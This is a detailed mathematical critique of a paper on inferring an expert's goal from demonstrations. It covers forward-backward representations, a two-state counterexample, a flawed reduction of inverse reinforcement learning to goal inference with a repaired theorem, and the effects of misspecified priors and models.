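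The result doesn't depend on the factor of 10. Let $x = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward per step at the goal. The wedding is more probable than the flight if

$$\frac{x}{3 + x} > \frac{x^2}{1 + x + 2x^2}.$$

Both sides are positive, so we can multiply out and divide by $x$, which leaves $1 + x + 2x^2 > 3x + x^2$, or

$$(x - 1)^2 > 0.$$

This is true for every positive reward, because then $x$ is greater than 1. Changing the temperature only changes $x$, so an observer who guesses the temperature wrongly will still find the wedding more probable than the flight, though the size of the difference depends on the guess. With $x = 2$, the wedding has a probability of 0.48 and the flight 0.44. As $x$ grows, the probabilities approach limits of two thirds and one third. They go no further because even someone who wants to fly and always chooses the best action is indifferent between leaving now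 and leaving one step later, so he boards at once half the time.

The prior can still overturn the result. With $x = 10$, the evidence favours the wedding by 1.62 to 1. If the observer is at an airfield where two-thirds of passengers come for the ride and the rest are going to weddings, the flight becomes the slightly more probable goal, at 0.55.

Wantlin and colleagues describe $Z_g$ as the average reward over all possible trajectories, and say that a demonstration with above-average reward makes its goal more likely. The intuition is right, but the average has to be of the exponentiated reward. The average weight of the four paths is 52.75 under the flight goal and 3.25 under the wedding goal. FFW's weight is 1.9 times the average under the flight goal and 3.1 times the average under the wedding goal, so the wedding goal is more likely.

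Averaging the plain rewards gives a tie. The four paths average 1.25 steps in flight, and FFW has 2. They average 0.25 steps at the wedding, and FFW has 1. FFW is 0.75 above the average in both cases.

### Inferring a reward from visits

Wantlin and colleagues argue that a rival method makes the flight mistake. The method uses a *forward-backward (FB) representation*, a model trained in advance that is meant to give a good policy for any reward without further training. Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced FB representations in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

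It relies on the fact that the value of a policy is linear in the reward. Write $M^{\pi}(s_0, a_0, s)$ for the expected number of discounted visits to state $s$ after taking action $a_0$ in state $s_0$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The value of the action is the sum over states of visits times reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_0, a_0) = \sum_s M^{\pi}(s_0, a_0, s)\, r(s).$$

If a machine knew the visits for every policy, it could evaluate any new reward with a single sum. There are far too many policies for that, so the FB representation covers only a family of them, $\pi_z$, with one policy for each vector $z$ of, say, a hundred numbers. It splits the visits of each policy into two learned factors,

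$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0, a_0, s) = F(s_0, a_0, z)^{\top} B(s)\, \rho(s),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the share of the training data that lies in state $s$. The *forward* factor $F$ describes where the policy leads from $s_0$, and the *backward* factor $B$ describes the state that it may reach. Putting this into the sum gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}(s_0, a_0) = F(s_0, a_0, z)^{\top} \sum_s \rho(s)\, r(s)\, B(s).$$

The sum on the right is a vector of the same length as $z$, so the machine can set $z$ equal to it. The value of each action is then $F(s_0, a_0, z)^{\top} z$. During training, the machine defines $\pi_z$ as the policy that always takes the action with the highest value. Since these are $\pi_z$'s own action values, $\pi_z$ is optimal for the reward that produced $z$.

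Touati and Ollivier prove that this works for every bounded reward if the two factors are exact. In a finite world, exact factors exist if $z$ contains enough numbers. If the factors are slightly wrong, the loss is at most proportional to the error. To reach a single target, the machine sets $z$ to the target's $B$. To also avoid a state, it subtracts a multiple of that state's $B$. For example, to reach the bakery but avoid the dog's corner, it subtracts a multiple of the corner's $B$ from the bakery's $B$.

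Everything above starts from a known reward or target. An imitator has only a demonstration, so it needs a rule for turning the demonstration into $z$. Wantlin and colleagues criticize the rule that sums $B$ over the states the expert visited, $z = \sum_t B(s_t)$. They argue that this rule would pick the wrong reward even if FB had learned the optimal policy for every reward.

### The two-state counterexample

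Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and is almost the same as the unreliable bridge. The expert starts in $s_1$, the near bank. Action $a_1$ keeps her there, and $a_2$ takes her to $s_2$, the far bank, half the time and otherwise leaves her in $s_1$. Once she reaches the far bank, she stays there whatever she does. The expert always chooses $a_2$, so she evidently prefers the far bank.

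After $t$ steps she is still on the near bank with probability $1/2^t$. If later steps count for less by the discount factor $\gamma$, the near bank's share of her visits is

$$(1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)^t = \frac{1 - \gamma}{1 - \gamma/2},$$

and the far bank has the remaining $\frac{\gamma/2}{1 - \gamma/2}$. The near bank has the larger share when $\gamma$ is less than $2/3$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

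Wantlin and colleagues now take $B$ to be *one-hot*, meaning a vector with a 1 in the state's position and 0 everywhere else. Summing $B$ then counts the visits to each state, and they treat each state's share of the visits as its inferred reward. The near bank gets the higher reward, so an imitator following the best policy for that reward never leaves it, which is the opposite of what the expert did.

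Goal inference avoids this mistake. In the unreliable bridge example, each attempt to cross raises the probability that the far bank is the goal, whatever the discount factor and even if the attempt fails.

A discount factor below $2/3$ is very low, since it means that a reward only six steps away has lost more than nine tenths of its value. But the example generalises. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$ instead of one half, the expert is still on the near bank after $t$ steps with probability $(1-q)^t$, and the two shares become

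$$\frac{1 - \gamma}{1 - \gamma(1 - q)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\gamma q}{1 - \gamma(1 - q)}.$$

The near bank has the larger share, and the imitator makes the error, when

$$q < \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $q = 1/2$ this gives $\gamma < 2/3$ again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error occurs if an attempt succeeds less than about 11 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the success rate must be below about 1 per cent, which means the expert needs more than 99 attempts on average. The rule goes wrong when reaching the goal takes a long time compared with the period over which rewards still count.

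### What FB imitation actually prescribes

The rule in the counterexample comes from *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* by Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), including Touati and Ollivier. It is one of several rules in that paper. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* that the same pretrained model supports behaviour cloning, reward inference and distribution matching. The published visit rule differs from the one in the counterexample in two ways that affect the result.

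First, it doesn't discount. Pirotta and colleagues set $z$ to the plain average of $B$ over the states that the expert reached after the start, so the inferred reward depends on the length of the demonstration and not on the discount factor. Suppose for now that the average acts directly as a reward, as Wantlin and colleagues assume. In a ten-step demonstration with $q = 1/2$, the near bank gets more visits than the far bank only if the first six attempts all fail, which has probability 1/64. The error returns when crossing takes a long time relative to the length of the demonstration. In a thousand-step demonstration, the near bank gets more than half of the visits on average when $q$ is below about 0.0016.

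Second, the average of $B$ doesn't act directly as a reward. We can write it as

$$\sum_s \rho_e(s)\, B(s) = \sum_s \rho(s)\, \frac{\rho_e(s)}{\rho(s)}\, B(s),$$

where $\rho_e(s)$ is the share of the expert's visits that went to state $s$. Comparing this with the formula for $z$ shows which reward the machine will optimise. It is $\rho_e(s)/\rho(s)$, the expert's visits divided by the visits in the training data, and Pirotta and colleagues define their rule by this ratio. The counterexample leaves out the division. That is harmless only if the training data cover both banks equally.

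With two states, the division makes the imitator leave the near bank, as it should, exactly when the near bank accounts for a larger share of the visits in the training data than of the expert's visits. Suppose the data come from an explorer who chooses between the two actions at random, and count the explorer's visits in the same discounted way as the expert's. With $\gamma = q = 1/2$, the explorer has 80 per cent of its visits on the near bank, against 67 per cent for the expert. The inferred reward is $0.67/0.80 = 0.83$ for the near bank and $0.33/0.20 = 1.67$ for the far bank, so the imitator crosses. Because this explorer leaves at half the expert's rate, it always has a larger share of its visits on the near bank. The rule therefore gives the right answer for every $\gamma$ and every $q$, which removes the counterexample.

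Other training data make the error worse. Suppose the random explorer runs for a hundred steps without going back to the start. It crosses after a few attempts and then can't return, so it spends about 3 per cent of its time on the near bank. Now take a four-step demonstration in which the expert's first attempt fails and her second succeeds. Three of the four states she reaches are on the far bank, so an observer who only counted visits would get the right answer. But dividing the expert's share of visits by the explorer's gives the near bank a reward of $0.25/0.03 = 8.3$ and the far bank $0.75/0.97 = 0.77$, so the imitator stays on the near bank.

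Dividing by the training data thus partly replaces the partition function, since it lowers the inferred reward of states that are easy to end up in. In the traveller's world, an explorer who boards or stays at random spends 54 per cent of its steps in flight and 17 per cent at the wedding. A traveller who takes the path FFW spends two thirds of its steps in flight and one third at the wedding. Dividing the traveller's shares by the explorer's gives an inferred reward of 1.23 for the flight and 2.0 for the wedding, whereas a plain count of visits would make the flight twice as rewarding as the wedding.

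The difference matters if the world changes. An imitator would board at once under either reward, so nobody would notice the error in the plain count in the original world. If a train service then opened that reached the wedding within the first step, an imitator planning with the plain count would still fly, while one planning with the ratio would take the train.

But $\rho$ depends on how someone collected the training data, whereas $Z_g$ depends on what the expert could have done from her starting point in the time she had, so the two need not agree. The dependence on the data also arises outside imitation. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general recipe for models of this type as a least-squares fit of the reward over the training data. In imitation, this dependence is awkward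 because two FB models of the same town, trained on different walks, can infer different rewards from the same demonstration.

The identity above holds for any $B$, so the one-hot features are not another weak point. If the two factors are exact, $\pi_z$ is optimal for the reward $\rho_e(s)/\rho(s)$ whatever the features are.

The features matter when $z$ is too short for an exact representation. Touati and Ollivier point out that the machine then treats as zero any part of the reward uncorrelated with $B$. The inferred reward is a blurred version of the ratio, and the blurring could remove the error in one world and cause it in another. It is also unclear how close training comes to exact factors. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, two of whom also wrote the counterexample, describe FB's training objective and learning behaviour as "mysterious" in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize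 All Rewards?*

### Which rules escape the objection

Pirotta and colleagues also give a regularised version of the visit rule, which uses the reward $\rho_e(s)/(\rho(s) + \rho_e(s))$. The reward stays below 1 even in states that the training data hardly cover, but it ranks the states in the same order as the plain ratio. In a world with two states only the order matters, so this rule fails whenever the plain one does.

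Their behaviour-cloning rule does escape. It searches for the $z$ whose policy makes the expert's actions most probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t).$$

On the riverbank, every attempt to cross has a high probability under a policy that leaves and a low one under a policy that stays, so the search picks a policy that leaves. This holds whatever the discount, the success rate or the training data, as long as the FB policies are right. Unlike the visit rule, this rule requires the expert's actions. Later work has used this kind of rule as its standard FB imitator. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, choose $z$ for their main baseline by minimising the gap between the actions of $\pi_z$ and the expert's, and the counterexample does not affect that baseline.

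The matching rules also avoid this problem, although they use only states. They look for a policy $\pi_z$ that visits states in the same proportions as the expert, or whose visits have the same average features. With enough demonstrations, only the policy that leaves matches the expert's visits exactly. Pirotta and colleagues compare visits separately for each starting state along the demonstration, because averaging over starting states can hide a difference. For example, a policy that swaps two states at every step has the same average visits as a policy that never moves, if both start in each state equally often. Another of their rules checks whether the visits of $\pi_z$ are consistent with the expert's next step, and the policy that leaves passes as well.

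On their conference poster, Wantlin and colleagues criticise the FB line of work for assuming that matching distributions is enough to infer the expert's policy. The two-state example doesn't support such a broad criticism. Matching means reproducing the proportions in which the expert visited the two banks, and only a policy that leaves can do that. The visit rule instead turns those proportions into a reward and maximises it, which sends the imitator to the most rewarding state, so it no longer reproduces the proportions.

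The matching rules also have a weakness when there is only one demonstration. If the expert tries to cross four times and fails each time, every state she reaches is on the near bank, so the policy that matches her best is to stay there. The behaviour-cloning rule would count the same demonstration as four attempts to leave.

Matching the expert's behaviour also doesn't settle what she wants. If later rewards count for less, a traveller who never makes mistakes boards at once whether she loves flying or wants to get to the wedding. Both rewards lead to the same visits, so a matching rule can return either. The goal posterior can distinguish them because it is based on a model in which the expert sometimes chooses badly, and the probability of each departure from the plan depends on how much reward she would lose by it. By waiting one step, she would lose everything if she wants the wedding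 but very little if she loves flying.

The behaviour-cloning rule minimises the negative log of the product $\prod_t \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t)$, the same kind of product that gives the likelihood of a goal in the causal version. Pirotta and colleagues search over every $z$, and so over every reward that the model can represent, and keep the best one. An observer could instead use an FB model to compute a goal posterior by trying only the vectors $z = B(g)$ that belong to goals, multiplying each product by the prior $p(g)$, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

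The policies would need enough randomness to give an occasional wrong turn some probability. Touati and Ollivier already use randomised policies with a fixed temperature in training. The values used to compute those policies leave out the entropy term, so the expert assumed in this posterior would not be exactly the maximum-entropy expert.

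## The proof that inverse reinforcement learning reduces to goal inference

An observer can work out the goal posterior by hand for four paths or twenty corners, but not for a robot whose state has 29 numbers. Wantlin and colleagues instead train a model $q(g \mid \tau)$ to estimate the posterior directly from the trajectory. Their Lemma 4.2 is meant to show that this training solves the original IRL problem:

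$$\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid g)\,\|\,p^{*}(\tau \mid g)\big)\Big] \;\Longrightarrow\; \max_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g),\, \tau \sim p^{*}(\tau \mid g)}\big[\log q_{\xi}(g \mid \tau)\big].$$

Here $p_E(\tau \mid g)$ is the probability that an expert with goal $g$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $p^{*}(\tau \mid g)$ is the probability that the maximum-entropy model gives it. The problem on the left is IRL, which looks for reward parameters $\theta$ that make the model behave as much like the expert as possible. In the problem on the right, we draw a goal, let the model pursue it, and adjust the parameters $\xi$ of $q$ so that $q$ gives that goal a high probability based on the model's behavior. Wantlin and colleagues' conclusion is true under conditions that we can state exactly, but their proof has gaps.

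### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Written out, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$, the average log-ratio of their probabilities, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters, because the average is taken over the first. In the example of the flight and the wedding, a traveller who wants the wedding takes the path FFW with probability $10/13$ under the model, and each of the other three paths with probability $1/13$. A traveller who loves flying takes FFW and HFF with probability $100/211$ each, and rarely takes the other two. The divergence is 0.48 with the wedding traveller's distribution first and 0.60 with the flight lover's first.

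### The steps of the published proof

The proof starts from the average divergence between expert and model, taken over goals. Suppose that expert and model draw their goals from the same prior. The prior then cancels inside the logarithm,

$$\log \frac{p(g)\, p_E(\tau \mid g)}{p(g)\, p^{*}(\tau \mid g)} = \log \frac{p_E(\tau \mid g)}{p^{*}(\tau \mid g)},$$

so the average divergence equals the divergence between the joint distributions of goals and trajectories, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E(\tau, g)\,\|\,p^{*}(\tau, g))$. If the priors differed, the joint divergence would also include the divergence between the priors.

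We can also build each joint distribution the other way round, by drawing a trajectory first and then a goal given that trajectory. The chain rule for KL divergence then splits the joint divergence in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau, g)\,\|\,p^{*}(\tau, g)\big) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau)\,\|\,p^{*}(\tau)\big)}_{\text{trajectory part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(g \mid \tau)\,\|\,p^{*}(g \mid \tau)\big)\Big]}_{\text{posterior part}}.$$

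The trajectory part measures whether the model predicts the right mix of trajectories, ignoring goals, and the posterior part measures whether it attributes the right goals to those trajectories. The proof is correct up to this point.

Wantlin and colleagues then continue with the trajectory part alone. It contains $p^{*}(\tau)$, which is a sum over every possible goal and so is hard to compute. *Variational inference* is the standard way round such sums: it replaces them with an optimisation over an approximate posterior $q$. For any $q$ at all,

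$$\log p^{*}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(g) + \log p^{*}(\tau \mid g) - \log q(g \mid \tau)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid \tau)\,\|\,p^{*}(g \mid \tau)\big).$$

The expectation on the right is called the *evidence lower bound*, because the divergence after it can't be negative. Changing $q$ doesn't change the left-hand side, so raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. The best $q$ is therefore the model's posterior.

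In the appendix, this becomes a chain of equalities from minimising the trajectory part over $\theta$, to maximising the bound over $\xi$, to minimising the divergence between $q$ and the posterior. Even if we read each equals sign as "has the same solution", the unknown changes from $\theta$ to $\xi$. For a fixed reward, the trajectory part doesn't depend on $q$. The argument also drops the posterior part, which is the only place where the expert's own $p_E(g \mid \tau)$ occurs.

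The last step changes the divergence. The bound contains $\log p^{*}(\tau \mid g)$, which Wantlin and colleagues say they cannot evaluate, though they can sample from the distribution by running their trained policy. So they turn to a method that needs only samples, from Ambrogioni, Berezutskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Amortized Inference for Likelihood-Free Variational Marginalization*. "Amortised" means that one trained model answers for every trajectory, so that the cost of inference falls almost entirely in training. "Forward" means that the true distribution comes first in the divergence. With $k(\tau)$ as any fixed distribution over trajectories,

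$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{*}(\tau, g)\,\|\,q(g \mid \tau)\,k(\tau)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_{p^{*}}\big[\log q(g \mid \tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^{*}}\left[\log \frac{p^{*}(\tau, g)}{k(\tau)}\right].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g),\, \tau \sim p^{*}(\tau \mid g)}\big[\log q(g \mid \tau)\big].$$

Minimising it is the right-hand problem of the lemma.

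The claim that the likelihood can't be evaluated is exaggerated. In the causal version of the model, the likelihood of a goal is proportional to the product of the action probabilities, which the imitator's own policy supplies. For a short list of goals, the imitator could compute the posterior without training $q$. With a continuous space of goals, it would have to search or sample after each demonstration, whereas a trained $q$ gives a result immediately.

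The switch also changes which trajectories the average is taken over. The usual reverse method trains $q$ on real data, while the forward method trains it on trajectories that the model generates. Ambrogioni and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits. The forward method was much better at recovering the hidden variables behind generated images, which they say was to be expected because it had trained on generated images and the reverse method on real ones. The forward method was also slightly better at reconstructing real images, but in that experiment the generator had learned from real images.

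### Why nobody has to compute the partition function

The posterior contains $Z_g$ but the loss doesn't, because the practice runs already account for it. Suppose the imitator practises each of the traveller's three goals 1,000 times. About 769 of the wedding runs take the path FFW, as do 474 of the flight runs and one of the home runs. To minimise the loss on these 1,244 runs, $q$ has to match the proportions of the goals among them, 0.62 for the wedding and 0.38 for the flight. These are the probabilities we got earlier by dividing each weight by its partition function.

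The totals 13 and 211 are not used this time because the counts already include them. The flight runs split between two equally good paths, and fewer of the 1,000 are FFW.

Eysenbach and colleagues note that the log of the partition function, $\log Z_g$, is the highest expected reward plus entropy that any policy can achieve. When outcomes are certain, training an imitator to learn the best policy for a goal therefore already solves the problem that defines $Z_g$. Their own algorithm, however, estimates $Z_g$ explicitly by averaging the exponentiated rewards of a batch of past experience under each task.

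If the policy is not fully trained, the implied partition function is wrong too, and goals that the imitator is bad at reaching will look less likely than they are. For example, if the imitator catches the wedding flight on only 50 per cent of its practice runs instead of 77 per cent, the odds in favour of the wedding after FFW fall from 1.62 to 1.05.

### Where the expert went

For a fixed model, the loss does what it should. We can rewrite it as

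$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{p^{*}(\tau)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{*}(g \mid \tau)\,\|\,q(g \mid \tau)\big)\Big] + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the uncertainty about the goal that remains even after the best possible inference. The divergence reaches zero exactly when $q$ is the model's posterior. Ambrogioni and colleagues prove this for every observation that the model can generate. On a trajectory with zero probability under the model, the loss leaves $q$ free to be anything, and in practice the same is true of trajectories too rare to turn up in training.

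But the expert doesn't appear in this loss. Wantlin and colleagues show this change on their poster with an arrow from an average over expert trajectories to an average over the model's. Training would produce the same $q$ if every expert acted at random, so training alone can't make $q$ right about experts.

A contrived example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that travellers who want the wedding behave as the model predicts for flight lovers, and vice versa. People who want to stay at home behave as modelled, and the three goals are equally common. The overall mix of paths then matches the model's prediction, so the trajectory part of the divergence is zero. All of the error is in the posterior part, which the proof leaves out and which equals $(0.48 + 0.60)/3 = 0.36$. After FFW, $q$ gives the wedding a probability of 0.62, but only 38 per cent of the people who take that path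 want it.

The reward parameters $\theta$ have also disappeared. The goal completely determines the goal reward, so unless something like the temperature is unknown, the left-hand side of the lemma has nothing to minimise over and is just a number that measures how well the model fits the expert. The arrow therefore can't be an equivalence between two optimisations.

The earlier method that Wantlin and colleagues build on does have parameters to learn. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, train on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks. They learn a reward function that depends on a hidden task variable $m$, together with a model $q(m \mid \tau)$ that infers the variable from one demonstration. Their objective has two parts:

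$$\max_{\theta,\, \xi}\; -\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\tau \mid m)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m),\, \tau \sim p_{\theta}(\tau \mid m)}\big[\log q_{\xi}(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

The first part fits the reward to the experts, and the second trains the inference model with the same loss as before. More recent work in this line still learns both a reward function and an inference model. One example is *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), which deals with large populations of interacting agents.

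This gives a better argument for the reduction than the one in the appendix. Replacing the learned reward with the fixed family of goal rewards makes the first part of the objective constant, so maximising the objective means maximising the second part, which is goal inference. The argument takes two lines and needs no variational bound. But the constant can be large, and it is zero only if we assume that experts behave like the model.

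Yu and colleagues' objective also includes a term that favors high mutual information between $m$ and the trajectory, which measures how much the trajectory reveals about the task. Without this term, the learned reward might not depend on $m$. Wantlin and colleagues keep the term when they derive their loss, but with fixed goals and rewards, it too is constant.

### A repaired theorem

The result that Wantlin and colleagues need is that $q(g \mid \tau)$ equals $p_E(g \mid \tau)$, the true probability of each goal among experts who produce that trajectory. It follows from five conditions:

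1. For every goal, the expert behaves like the model, so $p_E(\tau \mid g) = p^{*}(\tau \mid g)$. This covers the temperature, the dynamics, the starting states and the length of the demonstration.
2. The goals that the imitator practises come from the same prior as the experts' goals.
3. The imitator has trained its policy to optimality for every goal, so that its practice runs have the distribution $p^{*}(\tau \mid g)$.
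4. The family of functions from which training chooses $q$ is rich enough to contain the model's posterior.
5. Training finds the $q$ that minimises the expected loss.

The third condition implies that the practice runs are samples from the model, so the loss is the one above. The fourth and fifth then imply that $q$ is the model's posterior. The first and second imply that the expert and the model have the same joint distribution of goals and trajectories, and hence the same posterior. So $q$ equals the expert's posterior for every trajectory that the expert could produce, apart from a set with total probability zero.

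Wantlin and colleagues adopt the first condition as a modelling assumption and state the second and third. With the trajectory formula, the third condition can hold in general only if outcomes are certain, and Yu and colleagues prove their version of it under that restriction. Taking $p^{*}$ to be the causal version removes the restriction. The fourth condition depends on the network that represents $q$. On the fifth, *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls the error that remains when training stops short of the optimum the *amortisation gap*.

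The proof does not use the maximum-entropy formula. It relies on the imitator's practice looking like expert behaviour, so the theorem would still hold if experts followed some other rule and the imitator practised by the same rule.

The first steps of the published proof do have a use, because they show what happens when the expert only resembles the model. Write $p_{\text{train}}(g)$ for the prior that the imitator practises with, and suppose that the last three conditions hold. The trajectory part can't be negative, so the posterior part is at most the whole joint divergence:

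$$\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(g \mid \tau)\,\|\,q(g \mid \tau)\big)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid g)\,\|\,p^{*}(\tau \mid g)\big)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(g)\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}(g)\big).$$

If the model is nearly right about how experts behave and how common their goals are, $q$ is nearly right on average about what they want. The error can be as large as the bound allows: in the example of the travellers who swapped behaviour, both sides of the inequality equal 0.36.

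### Three meanings of "consistent"

Wantlin and colleagues call their method consistent, which can mean at least three things here. In their list of contributions, they say the method "correctly infers the user's goal", but just before the lemma they claim only that it infers the correct distribution over goals.

It can mean that the posterior is calibrated, which is what the repaired theorem proves. Among travellers who take the path FFW, 62 per cent want the wedding, so a calibrated observer gives the wedding a probability of 0.62. If the observer has to name one goal and chooses the wedding, the answer is wrong 38 per cent of the time.

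Statisticians usually call an estimate consistent if it converges on the truth as evidence accumulates. The theorem doesn't establish convergence, which can fail even when all five conditions hold, because it depends on whether rival goals lead to different behaviour. In the two-step town example, the eleven corners that the woman couldn't reach all predict the same random walking, so even a million two-step demonstrations from that start would leave them tied.

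In IRL, calling a reward consistent with a demonstration can also mean that the demonstration is optimal for that reward. Goal inference doesn't guarantee this kind of consistency either. If a traveller stays at home for two steps and then boards a flight (HHF), the demonstration isn't optimal for any of the three goals, but the posterior probabilities are still 0.42 for home, 0.36 for the wedding and 0.22 for the flight.

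The comparison with the forward-backward representation mixes these meanings. The two-state counterexample shows a failure of optimality, but Wantlin and colleagues claim calibration for their own method.

Goal inference can fail the optimality test in the same world. Suppose four out of five people at the unreliable bridge want the near bank, and the observer sees one attempt to cross. The attempt favours the far bank by about 3.2 to 1, but the prior favours the near bank by 4 to 1, so the near bank is still the more probable goal, at 56 per cent. An imitator that acted on this inference would stay put. If the attempt fails and the woman tries again, and each attempt is treated as a separate one-step choice, the far bank becomes the more probable goal. The visit rule in the counterexample does worse, because more demonstrations don't correct it.

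### What a wrong prior does

The second condition of the theorem is hard to meet, because the imitator practises before it has seen any expert. Its choice of practice goals becomes the prior in $q$:

$$\frac{q(\text{wedding} \mid \tau)}{q(\text{flight} \mid \tau)} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(\text{wedding})}{p_{\text{train}}(\text{flight})} \times \frac{p^{*}(\tau \mid \text{wedding})}{p^{*}(\tau \mid \text{flight})}.$$

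With equal priors, the odds for the wedding after FFW are 1.62 to 1. If training proposed the flight five times as often as the wedding, the odds would fall to 0.32 to 1. If home were also as rare as the wedding in training, $q$ would give the flight a probability of 0.75, and the imitator would infer that this traveller loves flying. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the loss would still be at its minimum.

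An observer who knows both priors can correct this afterwards by multiplying $q(g \mid \tau)$ by $p_E(g)/p_{\text{train}}(g)$ and rescaling. One trip isn't enough evidence to outweigh the factor of 5, but if the same traveller took four separate trips and chose FFW each time, the likelihood would favour the wedding by 6.9 to 1.

Wantlin and colleagues have their imitator propose states that it has rarely visited. This is a sensible way to explore, but there is no reason for those to be the states that experts most often want. The pseudocode also takes the goals in each training batch from states that the imitator reached later in the same run. If the update of $q$ uses these goals instead of the ones the policy was pursuing, $q$ learns to predict where runs lead, and the theorem doesn't apply.

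### Fitting trajectories and predicting goals

Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, argue that most goal-prediction methods can predict people's actions well but still infer their goals poorly. These methods fit a model of trajectories given goals and then apply Bayes' rule. This gives the correct posterior over goals if the model matches the true distributions, but a model estimated from limited, noisy data can give a poor one.

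Gaurav and Ziebart therefore tune the reward parameters to maximise the probability of the true goal given part of a trajectory. Ordinary fitting adjusts the parameters until the behaviour predicted for the true goal matches the behaviour observed. Their gradient also subtracts the corresponding mismatch for every candidate goal, weighted by that goal's current probability under the model. Behaviour that the model predicts equally well for every goal cancels out, so the parameters adapt to behaviour that distinguishes the goals. The objective can have several local maxima, so they start from the parameters that ordinary fitting finds.

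They tested this on recordings of 18 people steering a robot's arm towards one of several hanging balls. When the arm was 60 per cent of the way along its path, their version picked the right ball 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for the model fitted to trajectories. At 20 per cent, the two were equally accurate. These accuracies are all close to multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests a small test set. On videos of everyday activities, accuracy at the 60 per cent mark rose from 84.1 to 90.1 per cent, but recall averaged over the classes fell from 94.2 to 87.5 per cent.

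More data would not always remove the gap. Suppose people walk down a street with nine corners, then half turn left for a bakery and half turn right for a library, apart from occasional mistakes. At each corner they can go straight on or make a detour round the block. They like looking at shop windows, so they go straight on only 60 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of them take the correct turn at the end. A simple model has one parameter $\beta$, the probability of choosing the better action at any of the ten decisions.

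The value of $\beta$ that best fits the trajectories is the average over the decisions, $(9 \times 0.60 + 0.95)/10 = 0.635$. An observer with this model who sees someone turn left gives the bakery a probability of 0.635, because the detours are equally likely for both goals and cancel. The correct probability is 0.95, which is also the $\beta$ that best predicts goals. The two objectives give different values of $\beta$, however much data there is, because the model is misspecified and no single $\beta$ describes these people. If they chose equally carefully at every decision, both objectives would give the same $\beta$.

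The loss of Wantlin and colleagues has the same form as Gaurav and Ziebart's, the log-probability of the goal given the trajectory. But Gaurav and Ziebart average it over real people whose goals they know, while Wantlin and colleagues average it over the imitator's own practice. An imitator that practised on this street with $\beta = 0.635$ would learn to give the bakery a probability of 0.635, which would minimize its loss. To learn that the probability should be 0.95, it would need demonstrations by people whose goals were already known, and zero-shot imitation provides none.

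## When one demonstration singles out the goal

A calibrated posterior can still leave several goals in play. To see when a demonstration decides between two of them, $g$ and $g'$, we take the logarithm of the odds. Under the causal version of the model,

$$\log \frac{p(g \mid \tau)}{p(g' \mid \tau)} = \log \frac{p(g)}{p(g')} + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{g'}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

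The observer starts from the prior log-odds and adds one term per step. The term is positive if the action is more likely under $g$, negative if it is more likely under $g'$, and zero if it is equally likely under both. A step without a choice, such as sitting on a plane, always adds zero.

If $g$ is the true goal, a step in state $s$ adds on average

$$\sum_a \pi_g(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_g(a \mid s)}{\pi_{g'}(a \mid s)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_g(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{g'}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

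The average is positive unless the two policies agree in that state. A single step can mislead the observer, but the average step can't.

If the woman walking to the bakery almost never makes a mistake and has unlimited time, each of her actions all but rules out every goal that a different action would have served better.

| Action | Corners that could still be her goal |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20 |
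| East from home | 16 |
| East over the bridge | 12 |
| North | 9 |
| North, arriving at the bakery | 6 |
| Stays put | 1 |

Her last action narrows down her goal the most. When she arrives at the bakery, she could still be on her way to five other corners, and she rules out all five by standing still.

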